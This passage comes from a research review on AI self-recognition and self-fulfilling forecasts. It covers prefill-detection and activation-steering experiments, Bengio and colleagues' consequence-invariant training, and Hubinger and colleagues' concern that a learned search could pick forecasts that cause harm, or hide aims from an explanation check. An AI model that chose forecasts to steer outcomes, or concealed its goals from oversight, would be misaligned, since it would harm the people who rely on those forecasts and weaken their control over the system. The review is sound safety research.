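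(change in H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β.

Here S − H is how much more surprising the token was than the model should have expected. The slope a was similar in the base and post-trained models, but β was strongly negative when the post-trained model was in a chat and close to zero otherwise. So in a chat, the post-trained model became more confident even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

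The researchers then averaged the activations for tokens of low, medium and high surprise, and steered the model towards each average. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and steering towards low surprise reduced it. They could also read the model's entropy from its activations, but steering that representation across a range of 0.93 changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 in chats and 0.06 on web text. The model used the representation of surprise but made little or no use of the one that matched its own uncertainty, much like the counting networks whose final layer held a readable count that had no effect.

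Post-trained models use information about how well a text fits their own predictions. It's less clear whether this amounts to recognising authorship. A language model's activations depend on the text it is given, so they would be the same if someone else supplied exactly the words the model would have written. The model can only infer that it wrote a text from how well the words fit its predictions.

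### Making a model disown its reply

Post-trained models also tend to settle on a topic before they start writing. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each of eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The post-trained Llama chose the same topic much more consistently than the base model for all eight requests. When the researchers began the post-trained model's reply with a prefill about another food ("Haggis is"), the model was less confident for the rest of the reply than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. The base model showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because the prefill narrowed a very open request.

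They then asked the model itself to judge whether researchers had written the start of its reply, and told it that there was a 50% chance they had. The model had to answer a question, examine its answer and finish with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

To find out what this verdict depended on, they changed the model's stored activations. As a language model reads, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value, which the model uses to draw on that token when it processes later ones. The researchers replaced the keys and values for the user's question with those from a different question. They did this after the model had finished its answer but before it began to examine that answer, so the activations for the answer stayed the same.

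In one test, the model answered "Think of a food" freely and correctly reported that nobody had prefilled its reply. The researchers then swapped in stored activations from "Describe haggis". The model, which had written about a different food, now reported a prefill. The swap produced this false report in all eight domains, which also included sports, philosophers and inventions, if success at any of several patching times is counted. At the first step alone, it worked in five.

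The reverse test began with a real prefill. The researchers asked the model to think of a food and made its reply begin with "Haggis is", which the model detected as a prefill. When they replaced the model's activations with those from "Describe haggis", it no longer judged the reply to be prefilled. They ran this test in the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the replacement, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

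This verdict seems to come from a different mechanism than the model's confidence in its own text. The researchers split the patch's effect into a part that lay along the representations of entropy and surprise and a remainder. The part along those representations left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect on the verdict.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intention at the user's tokens and compares its reply with that intention. But the patch replaced everything the model had stored about the question, including what the question was. Since "Describe haggis" calls for a reply about haggis rather than pizza, the model could have reached both verdicts by checking whether the reply suited the question, without storing any intention. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by patching between two open questions that differ slightly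 in wording but lead the model to choose different foods.

Research on rhyme, including tests of the same model, suggests that this concern is real. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patched three models as they wrote rhyming couplets. In Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, patching the word that the second line had to rhyme with had a large effect at every layer, while patching the line break after it had almost none. These two models may simply have drawn on the rhyme word directly when producing later words. In Gemma-3-27B alone, the useful information moved to the line break, at around layer 30, as one would expect if the model had prepared its rhyme before starting the line. Steering gave the same results as patching in each model.

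### Planting an intention

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried to change a model's apparent intention without changing the question. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled their replies with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether they had meant to say the word or had said it by accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

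Next, to find a pattern of activations that represented bread, he recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for many other words. Because the model was about to talk about bread, the resulting pattern might work as an artificial intention to say the word. He added this pattern to the activations at the tokens of the original sentence, before the prefill.

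With the pattern in place, Claude Opus 4.1 apologised for the word less often and more often claimed to have meant it. Sometimes it invented a reason for having thought of bread. Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, and another model judged whether each reply disowned the prefill. He did not count a reply as an apology if it first claimed the word and then disowned it, so the measure slightly overstates the effect.

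Two controls narrow down the explanation. In one, he added the pattern for a random other word to check whether any disturbance would reduce apologies. The drop depended on the pattern matching the prefilled word. In the other, he added the matching pattern later, during the question about whether the word was an accident. This did not produce a similar drop, so the "bread" pattern had to be present before the word appeared.

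The effect was strongest when Lindsey intervened slightly more than halfway through the network's layers. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it most clearly, and many other Claude models showed it more weakly. He suggests that some parts of the network may compare the word in the reply with what the model had predicted at earlier tokens. This check would help a post-trained model detect prefills, which people often use to get around its safety training. It would also help with ordinary text prediction, because an unlikely word is a clue to what may come next.

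The controls do not rule out that adding the "bread" pattern to the sentence's tokens made the sentence seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" a sensible answer to the original request. Lindsey checked that models could still copy out the sentence, so the pattern had not erased the text. But a model can copy a sentence correctly and still treat it as related to bread. The experiment shows that the model's verdict depends on its earlier activations, but it is less certain that the relevant part of those activations is an intention.

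### Steering claims of authorship

Recognising a whole text as one's own may depend on a more general representation. Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether the self-recognition direction they had found in Llama 3 8B affected the chat model's answers. They first removed the parts of the direction associated with simply saying "yes", "A" or "I".

Adding the direction at layers 14 to 16, at moderate strength, made the model always claim authorship, whoever had written the text, and subtracting it made the model always deny authorship. In a free conversation, the steered model claimed to have written a news article about election lawsuits that it would normally have attributed to a journalist.

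Steering can force a network into states that it would never reach by itself, so these perfect scores don't show that the model normally relies on the direction. Deleting the direction is a better test. When the researchers deleted it at layer 16 from the activations that produced the answer, the rate at which the model claimed authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%. Deletion had no effect on unrelated questions or on the base model, which could not recognise its own text. The chat model therefore uses the direction, although the experiment counted all its claims of authorship, correct or not.

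The researchers also changed how the model read a text by adding the direction to every token of the text, but not to the token that produced the answer. The model became more likely to say it had written the text. The method also worked when the model saw two texts and had to say which was its own. The answer in that test was "1" or "2", so a general tendency to say "me" would not have helped.

Deleting the direction from the texts had a much smaller effect. It lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer in 53% to 58% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, and one of the four results was not statistically significant. The model evidently has other ways to assess a text's style, and this direction matters more for turning that assessment into an answer.

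### Noticing that something is wrong

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) challenges related results from another of Lindsey's experiments, in which he told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. This looks like a model monitoring its own internal states, but a model might also succeed by noticing that something was unusual without identifying where.

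Singh and colleagues separated these possibilities by adding trials in which they changed the prompt but left the activations alone. For example, some prompts told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and must bring it up. In the original version of the test, where a model could only report an injected thought or report none, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma-3-27B behaved much like Claude. But they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed.

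The researchers then added a third option so that the models could say whether the interference was in the prompt or in the activations. Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose the activations. Gemma mostly said that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B, which had hardly ever reported an injection in the original version, did no better at telling the two apart.

They found a similar problem in experiments where models are given example sentences with labels derived from their own activations and have to label new ones. A simple classifier given only the input did about as well as the models. The researchers also tried shuffling the labels before using them to find a direction in the activations, so that the direction no longer matched the sentences' meaning. The models' accuracy then fell close to what they would get by always giving the most common label.

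These results may not apply fully to Claude, which the researchers could not test because outsiders have no access to its activations. The researchers report the injection settings at which each model did best, which for Llama meant layer 2 of 80. An injection that early is very close to a change in the input, so it may be especially hard to distinguish from one. Lindsey's injections, by contrast, worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network. The researchers note that some prompts probably produce nearly the same internal states as an injection, in which case no model could always tell the two apart.

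Their objection weakens the claim that models can detect when someone has tampered with their internal states. It is less of a problem for the prefill experiment, which they did not re-examine. If the model were only detecting anomalies, adding another unusual pattern should have made it more likely to flag the word "bread". Adding the matching pattern made it less likely to do so, and adding a random word's pattern did not have the same effect. The objection doesn't explain the self-recognition results either, because deleting a direction changed the model's answers without adding a foreign concept for it to detect.

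Singh and colleagues accept that a representation plays a causal role if changing it alters a model's behaviour. They deny that this proves introspection, by which they mean a separate process that monitors the model's other computations. A forecasting model could use an estimate of its own influence without such a process, just as it can use an estimate of a bank's debts without being able to report on its activations.

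### From authorship to influence

At most, these experiments show that post-trained models use information about whether they wrote something or meant to write it. None of them altered a model's estimate of how its words would affect a reader. Suppose an experimenter steers a bank forecaster until it identifies a forecast of 0.6 as its own. This should not change its forecast of the bank's failure unless the model also represents that the newspaper will print its number and that depositors will react.

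A single search found no studies that intervened on a forecasting model's representation of its own influence, but one search is not enough to establish that nobody has tried. The published interventions targeted only representations of authorship and intention, so they provide no evidence that any model uses an estimate of its own effect on the outcome it is forecasting.

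## Whether representing an influence leads to pursuing an outcome

Even if an experimenter found that a bank forecaster represents the effect of its forecasts and uses that representation, she still wouldn't know whether the model chooses forecasts to bring about particular outcomes. Researchers disagree about how likely a model is to do that, and their disagreement is clearest when accuracy alone doesn't determine which forecast to give.

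### Two forecasts with the same score

Suppose depositors at a bank care only whether the printed forecast reaches 0.5. The bank fails with probability 0.1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and with probability 0.9 otherwise. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are fixed points, with an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and every other forecast has a larger error. Exaggerating reduced the error for the earlier bank, which had one fixed point, but it doesn't here because a slightly different forecast doesn't change what depositors do.

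A self-consistent predictor and a score-maximising predictor therefore face the same tie between 0.1 and 0.9, and how it is broken determines whether the bank will probably survive. The tie-breaker could be as trivial as the order in which a program tries forecasts. A program that works up from 0 and stops at the first fixed point will report 0.1, and one that works down from 1 will report 0.9. A model that chose whichever forecast made the bank more likely to fail would also report 0.9. Choosing this way would not reduce its accuracy, so training on accuracy alone would do nothing to remove the tendency.

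If high forecasts instead made failure 95% likely, the expected squared error at that fixed point would fall to 0.0475. This would break the tie for a score-maximising predictor, which would report 0.95, but a self-consistent predictor could still report either fixed point.

### Training that ignores what forecasts cause

Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor can know all this about the bank without preferring either outcome, provided that developers use consequence-invariant training. Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset, and they may not use anything that happens after deployment, including the effects of its predictions, to adjust it or to decide which version to keep. This rules out rewarding answers for how people react to them and keeping whichever version forecast best after deployment, since that version might have done well by making outcomes more predictable.

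The predictor can still learn to forecast its own effects. Training penalises it for being wrong about whether a forecast would cause a bank run, but not for causing one.

As an exception, developers may add the observed results of deployment to the dataset for a later predictor. A crude model can drift to a fixed point if developers keep refitting it, as the newspaper's statistician showed. Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for steering outcomes, but a series of predictors could still steer them by accident.

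Because the predictor treats released forecasts as interventions, it can predict the outcome of each one separately. For the bank, it predicts 0.1 if the newspaper releases 0.1 and 0.9 if the newspaper releases 0.9. Both predictions are correct, so the predictor doesn't have to select one over the other.

A separate program, the scaffold, makes that choice. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

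q = Q(failure | do(release q)),

where Q is the predictor's probability. If several forecasts qualify, the scaffold picks one using an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none does, as with the intensive care patient, it can release the forecast that comes closest. In the bank example, a scaffold that counted bank failure as harm would release 0.1.

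The whole system is then pursuing an outcome, because it has chosen a forecast for the outcome it leads to. The difference is that the choice happens in code that people can read. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system containing their predictor may be an agent even if the predictor is not.

They also try to define the absence of a preference mathematically. In one example, a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and any forecast that gives a step to the right a probability between 25% and 75% makes itself true. A predictor could use this to push the counter towards a position it prefers. Their condition requires the predictor to treat mirror-image situations alike, so if its forecast favours a step right at −3, it must favour a step left by the same amount at +3. This prevents the predictor from steering the counter to +5 from both sides, but not from steering it to 0, because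 steering to 0 can treat mirror-image positions alike.

The protection is stronger when a situation has more symmetries of this kind, but Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many there are in practice. There is no obvious symmetry between a bank's failure and its survival, so it is unclear how much the condition would rule out in that case.

### How the safety bound works

The scaffold also uses the predictor as a guardrail, to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm. It withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise that risk above a set limit even with this check. Such a predictor would have to keep underestimating the harm.

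Their main safety result is that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

When all the networks that training could start from are grouped by loss, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training begins. C is the most that training can multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

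The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and to harm 100 users it would have to misjudge 100 turns with each. If one predictor in a hundred made the dangerous error on any given turn, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence.

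The case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if some property that lowers the loss happened to correlate with being dangerous.

The bound is of little use for the bank with two fixed points. It covers harms that require many coordinated errors, but one forecast is enough to ruin this bank, and a forecast of 0.9 isn't an error. In such cases, safety depends on the scaffold's rule.

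### The objection from learned search

Training can produce a network that searches for good outputs even if the developers never wrote a search procedure. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a model facing many inputs may do better by planning an answer than by memorising one for every situation. Researchers call a network that searches in this way a mesa-optimiser. Both next-word prediction and reinforcement learning can produce one. Its objective has to match the training objective only on the training data.

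Hubinger and colleagues distinguish possible language models by what each one tracks in the world and how it turns that into an output. A plain predictor outputs whatever it predicts is most likely to appear next. Another kind chooses the output with the lowest expected loss. Like the networks trained on old bank records, the two can't be told apart until people read their forecasts.

In the version of the bank example where high forecasts make failure 95% likely, the model that minimises its loss reports 0.95. It learned to search for accurate outputs, and here that search finds one that makes the outcome easier to predict, even though training never rewarded the model for affecting a bank.

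A model wouldn't need long-term goals to pursue an outcome. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a model that optimises only the accuracy of its current answer would score better if that answer made the outcome nearly certain, and that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. They consider it plausible, and potentially dangerous, that a model would maximise accuracy in this way, but they don't claim that models generally will.

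People's ability to ignore a forecast of something terrible gives them only limited protection. If they ignored such forecasts, the forecasts that fulfil themselves would be the ones that look good to readers, and people are poor judges of complicated futures. Some unwelcome forecasts would come true anyway. In the stock-price example, each investor who reads the forecast is better off selling, even though they would all prefer the price to rise.

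Hubinger and colleagues are nevertheless more hopeful about predictors than about other AI systems. A network that already has a good model of the world needs little extra machinery to aim at accurate prediction, whereas the goal of satisfying human preferences takes much more to specify. Training is therefore less likely to produce a predictor with some simpler goal instead. Knowledge of its own situation also does little to help a network predict text at first, though they expect it would eventually improve the predictions.

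The network also needs a rule for deciding which data source to predict, especially in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues worry that "do whatever gains the most power" could be a compact substitute for this rule, because a model with that goal could work out which predictions to give during training.

### The reply, and what it concedes

Bengio and colleagues respond that dangerous answers would cause serious harm only if the errors followed a coordinated pattern, whether they came from a learned search or from ordinary mistakes. Such patterns are rare among networks with any given loss. Training also doesn't reward a search for manipulating future data, because the dataset is fixed.

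Ten thousand coordinated errors are very unlikely if each arises separately, but a single search procedure could produce them all, which weakens this reply. Their likelihood therefore depends on how common such procedures are among networks that predict well, and we can't work that out by multiplying small probabilities. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous predictors might not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions where a network can vary a lot without changing its loss. In an ordinary forecaster that chooses its own answers, a preference between two equally accurate forecasts would be that kind of variation.

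Nobody can yet calculate C or R. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

The training experiments described earlier don't settle this question either. The results of Krueger and colleagues' simple tests are consistent with the argument for keeping consequences out of training, but the learners were too small to contain a search procedure.

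Bengio and colleagues add another safeguard, aimed at beliefs that a model holds but doesn't report. A component called the Explainer proposes reasons in plain language, such as "these deposits are uninsured". The predictor gives each reason a probability, which contributes to the final answer. A model with a hidden aim would then either have to reveal it among the reasons or be penalised in training for giving reasons that don't support its answer.

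They concede that this works only for beliefs that a model can put into words. Other internal representations might contain beliefs that never reach the Explainer, and a search procedure in the network's weights could give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that this steering would again require a coordinated pattern of errors, so for unspoken beliefs the argument still depends on C and R being small.

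### Reporting a set of probabilities

The tie between 0.1 and 0.9 arises because the forecaster has to name one number. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes that the forecaster instead report a set of probabilities, using a rule fixed in advance. The proposal aims to remove the forecaster's choice while leaving its influence, because people consult forecasters to decide how to act. For the same reason, Heitzig rejects blind forecasts, which assume that nobody will read them and so describe the wrong situation once someone has.

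Let f(C) be the chance of failure if the newspaper prints the set C. Requiring that f(C) belong to C isn't enough. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement, so the forecaster would still have to choose between them. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it, but readers would learn nothing from it.

Heitzig therefore allows for readers who narrow the set down and act on only part of it. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result:

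C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The empty set is a subset of C and represents a refusal to answer. The forecaster reports the smallest set that satisfies the equation. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that this set exists, because enlarging C can add possible reactions but never remove any. If forecasts have no influence, the set contains a single ordinary probability.

In the bank example, suppose the chance of failure is 0.3 if the newspaper prints nothing, and depositors who see several numbers respond to the average. Then 0.3 belongs in the set. Printing 0.3 leads to a 0.1 chance of failure, so 0.1 belongs too. Printing 0.1, or both numbers, also leads to 0.1, which is already in the set, so the newspaper prints {0.1, 0.3}.

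If the chance of failure without a forecast were 0.6, the same steps would give {0.6, 0.9}. This baseline therefore determines which fixed point appears, and a tiny difference near the threshold can change the result. A baseline of 0.49 gives {0.1, 0.49}, after which the bank will probably survive, while 0.51 gives {0.51, 0.9}, after which it will probably fail. A forecaster with a slightly biased estimate of the baseline could still determine whether the bank fails. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to unpublished reports, so forecasters could regain the choice that the rule removes through how they make those estimates.

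A variant of the rule also includes every fixed point. With a baseline of 0.3, the newspaper would print {0.1, 0.3, 0.9}, which favours neither fixed point but is little help to a depositor. Printing this set would still affect the outcome. Depositors would stay calm because its average is about 0.43, which would make the chance of failure 0.1.

Heitzig's example is a startup whose chance of success depends on the forecast that its founder and investors read. The fixed points are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the baseline is 0.4. The smallest set covers the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40, so it leaves out the optimistic fixed points at 0.8 and 0.9. The variant gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

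Reporting an interval can give a neater answer. Heitzig proves that under certain conditions, the smallest interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly asking for an updated forecast. For the earlier bank with one fixed point, this would be 0.3 to 0.6. The theorem requires the response function to be continuous and never to fall as the forecast rises. The reaction to an announced range must also lie within the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the bank with the 50% threshold, whose response function jumps, or self-defeating forecasts, for which the response function falls as the forecast rises.

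Accuracy scores for sets of probabilities are hard to design, so Heitzig would train a network only to predict what would happen after each possible report, and then use separate code to find the set. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar division between predictor and scaffold, although their scaffold releases a single answer.

### Why consequence-blindness is hard to define

Another approach is to build a predictor that never takes into account how making a prediction affects whether that prediction comes true. Hubinger and colleagues call this consequence-blindness, a term from the forum post *underspecification of oracle ai*. Consequence-invariant training, by contrast, restricts what developers reward but lets the predictor forecast its own effects.

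Specifying which effects the predictor must ignore is difficult. A forecast can have effects even if no one reads it, for example through another AI system that predicts it. The predictor's answers might also change which questions people ask next, so it could score better by encouraging easier ones.

A model's forecast can be linked to an outcome without causing it. Suppose the forecast stays in a sealed envelope, but another newspaper asks an identical copy of the model the same question and prints the answer. The first model's forecast can't reach depositors, but if it reports 0.9, the copy does too, and the bank will probably fail. A definition that covers only causal effects would allow the first model to choose 0.9 because of this link.

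Asking only about past events would avoid causal effects, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt this would be enough. The model might reason that similar models are making similar predictions. It might also treat its own existence as a fact that every prediction must fit, and so end up predicting itself.

They consider giving the model a causal decision theory, a way of choosing that counts only what an action causes. A "lonely" version would also ignore the model's direct effects on other agents. But they think it would be extremely hard to control which decision theory a model learns, and they aren't sure that decision theory is the right way to describe how a predictor relates to its predictions.

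### When beliefs and actions come apart

If training can't guarantee that a model has no preference among outcomes, researchers might hope to find one by examining the model's internal states. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried something similar in a much simpler setting. They had the language model gpt-oss-20b move around a small grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid, reasoned in text and chose one of four directions. They analysed 3,194 of these decisions.

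Probes could read much of the situation from the model's activations. Before the model reasoned, they identified whether it had the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy on situations outside their training data. They found the model's exact position only 34.8% of the time, but were within one step 95.5% of the time. All of these figures fell after the model reasoned. Accuracy dropped to about 89% for the key and the door, and to 13.1% for the exact position.

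The researchers also estimated which values for each situation best explained the model's choices. They then used these values to measure how much the model lost by not taking the best action for its decoded beliefs. Reasoning reduced this loss from 0.467 to 0.268 even though the decoded position had become less precise, so clearer beliefs don't explain the improvement. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

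The estimated values are an unreliable guide to what the model preferred. They predicted 29.2% of its actions in new situations before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's choices by placing part of the reasoning from one decision after the grid from another. The model gave the action that matched the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action it had originally chosen for that grid. Adding a single sentence that endorsed the model's second choice always changed the preferred action when the model had been less than 70% confident in the action it would eventually take. When the model had been at least 95% confident, the added sentence changed the preferred action 62.5% of the time.

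Changing activations was much less effective. The researchers edited the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where they could read how settled the model was on an action. Steering towards a particular action succeeded 3.6% of the time, no more often than steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision produced that decision's action 20.8% of the time.

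Okcu and colleagues caution that these failures don't show that the model doesn't use the information. The probe measured how settled the model was, whereas the edits were meant to change which action it chose. The edits also left the earlier reasoning in place, so the model could still use it.

A probe could find that a bank forecasting model accurately represents how a forecast of 0.9 would ruin the bank, even if the model reports 0.9 for an unrelated reason. Inferring the model's values from its choices would not establish whether it is pursuing the bank's failure. A program that reports 0.9 only because it tries high numbers first would also appear to value that outcome.

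Reading the model's reasoning may not show whether it has a lasting preference for predictable outcomes. Changes to the text had a large effect, but the model also followed reasoning that came from a different decision. A sentence such as "a higher forecast will make the outcome easier to predict" could therefore change its forecast even if the model had no such preference.

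## A test that separates representing, using and pursuing influence

Researchers have already published most of the parts of a test that could show whether a forecaster represents its influence, uses that representation, or chooses forecasts for their effects. The combined test is only a proposal. Its predicted results come from arithmetic, and nobody appears to have run it.

The test needs a forecaster whose influence the experimenter can adjust. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.3 + s × p when the newspaper prints a forecast of p, where s measures how strongly depositors react to the forecast. The original bank example had s = 0.5, and depositors ignore the forecast when s = 0.

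The experimenter could prompt an existing language model with facts about many such banks, from which it must infer the baseline of 0.3 and the strength of the reaction. She could also train a small network in a simulated town, as in the toy environments described earlier. She would know exactly what the small network's training rewarded, but the language model is closer to what people would consult.

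When s is below 0.7, this response function has exactly one fixed point in the usual range of forecasts. This avoids a problem Heitzig also raises, in which a predictor chooses among several self-fulfilling answers.

### What each kind of predictor would report

A blind predictor reports 0.3 whatever s is. A self-consistent predictor solves p = 0.3 + s × p and reports 0.3/(1 − s). A score-maximising predictor minimises its expected Brier loss, which for this bank is

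(1 − 2s)p² − (0.6 − s)p + 0.3.

For s below 0.5 this is a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is at

p = (0.6 − s) / (2(1 − 2s)).

The lowest point reaches 1 when s is about 0.467. A forecast can't exceed 1, so the best report stays at 1 for stronger reactions.

| s | Blind | Self-consistent | Score-maximising | Expected loss saved by leaving the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.001 |
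| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.545 | 0.75 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.04 |

An experimenter who tested only s = 0.4 could not tell the self-consistent predictor from the score-maximising one, because both would report the fixed point, 0.5, where the outcome is most uncertain. Moving the report away from 0.5 by a small amount d adds 0.36d² to the forecaster's loss through inaccuracy and removes only 0.16d² by making the outcome more predictable. Exaggeration therefore increases the loss here, although it reduces the loss at other fixed points.

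Changing the scoring rule would not help here if the new rule also treated failure and survival alike. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that when the response is linear, an accurate report strictly between 0 and 1 can't maximise any strictly proper score that treats both outcomes alike, except possibly at 0.5. With a baseline of 0.3 and s = 0.4, the fixed point is exactly 0.5.

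The last column of the table shows a more practical problem. At s = 0.2, a score-maximising predictor gains only 0.001 by leaving the fixed point, so ordinary training noise could easily outweigh the incentive. At s = 0.45, the two reports are far apart, but the gain is still tiny and the best report is very sensitive to errors in estimating s. A model that estimated s as 0.44 would report 0.67, and one that estimated it as 0.46 would report 0.875. Stronger reactions give a cleaner comparison. At s = 0.6, the fixed point is 0.75, the score-maximising report is 1, and the predictor gains nearly 0.09 by exaggerating.

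The experimenter should therefore vary s over the whole range and compare the curves. A score-maximising predictor reports less than the fixed point when s is below 0.4 and more when s is above it, and few other explanations would account for that crossing. The curves would also help identify a model that accounts for only two rounds of its readers' reactions. It would report 0.372 at s = 0.2, almost the same as the fixed point, but 0.525 at s = 0.5, where the fixed point is 0.6.

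She should write down the predicted reports before collecting any forecasts and keep them out of the prompts. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) likewise fixes the correct action for each trial in advance and hides it from the model. The action should change when the decisive fact changes and stay the same when only an irrelevant fact changes. In her test, the decisive fact is how strongly depositors react, and the bank's name is irrelevant.

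A model might also report 0.3 because it can't do the algebra. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal, and so tests ability first. In the bank example, the experimenter could ask the model which forecast another newspaper would have to print to be right. If the model answers 0.6 for the other newspaper but gives 0.3 as its own forecast, an inability to do the algebra doesn't explain the 0.3.

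### Swapping the reaction between two runs

If the model's reports follow one of these curves, it is using something in the prompt that varies with s. But it might only be matching familiar descriptions to familiar numbers, without estimating its influence. To find out, the experimenter uses a probe, with the controls described earlier, to look for a candidate representation of s, and then swaps that representation between runs.

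The swap is a precise form of activation patching called an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the model on a recipient prompt and a donor prompt, and copies only the part of the donor's activations that she believes carries s. In the notation of Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, the new activations are

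r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_recipient + QᵀQ r_donor.

The rows of Q are the chosen directions, expressed as orthogonal unit vectors. The first term removes the components along those directions from the recipient's activations, and the second adds the donor's components in their place.

The directions can come from a probe, or distributed alignment search can learn them from the swaps. For the search, the experimenter starts with a hypothesis about how the model computes its answer and works out what each swap should produce if the hypothesis is right. The search then adjusts Q until the outputs match these predictions as often as possible. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy. If the outputs are forecasts, the experimenter would have to decide how close the actual and predicted forecasts must be to count as a match.

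If she learns the directions by searching for ones that make the model output 0.6, she may find directions that merely push its output to 0.6. To guard against this, she should fit Q on some values of s and test it on others, or take the directions from a probe trained without the model's forecasts.

If the recipient and donor banks both have a baseline of 0.3, copying the donor's finished forecast has the same effect as copying its value of s, so the donor needs a different baseline to separate the two. In the following table, the recipient has a baseline of 0.3 and s = 0.5, and the donor has a baseline of 0.4 and s = 0.2.

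| Predictor | Recipient alone | Donor alone | Recipient with the donor's s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Self-consistent | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Score-maximising | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 |

If the patch had carried the finished forecast, the model would output the number in the donor's column. A self-consistent predictor that received only s should instead output 0.375, which is lower than the forecast from either run alone. An output of 0.375 would be good evidence that the model combines an estimate of its influence with a separate estimate of the baseline and uses the combination to stay accurate.

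A drop from 1 to about 0.333 would show that the model uses its estimate of s to find the best-scoring report. The two predictors have similar values after patching, but they start at 0.6 and 1, so they are unlikely to be confused. If a probe can read s but the patch changes nothing, the model may represent its influence without using it, although a patch can also fail for other reasons.

Another donor prompt can use the rival forecaster from the probe controls. Depositors in this prompt react as strongly as in the recipient, but the newspaper prints the rival's forecast and withholds the model's. If the directions encode the effect of the model's own forecast, the swap should lower a self-consistent predictor's forecast from 0.6 to 0.3. The forecast should not change if the directions encode only how strongly depositors react.

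### When a patch creates an unnatural state

A patch can change a forecast for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural activations, plotted as points on a plane, fill a disc of radius r. If an experimenter combines the horizontal position of one point at the edge with the vertical position of another, the result can lie 1.41r from the centre, a state the network never produces by itself.

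They found such departures with three popular methods, including steering with the difference between two averages and distributed alignment search. They stress that a departure doesn't by itself make a result wrong. It is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect what later layers compute.

An unnatural state is worrying when it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. In one worked example, a tiny network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and each class has two typical patterns of activation. Adding the average difference between the classes to either B pattern makes the network output A, as intended. But for one of the two patterns, the change depends entirely on a unit that no natural input activates. When Grant and colleagues moved the patched activations to the nearest blend of natural A patterns, the unit became inactive and the network no longer output A.

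A patch can also cause a change that appears only later. In an extension of the example, the same patched state gives the expected answer in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others. An experimenter who tested only the first kind of context would miss the third answer. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patches depart from natural activations and repeating the patches in varied contexts, although nobody can test every context.

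The bank experiment makes some of this easier, because the experimenter controls both the baseline and s. After patching s = 0.2 into a run with a baseline of 0.3, she can compare the result with activations from real runs that have those values. If only weak banks have jumpy depositors in her prompts, the patch will create a combination the network has never been given, so her prompts should include every combination.

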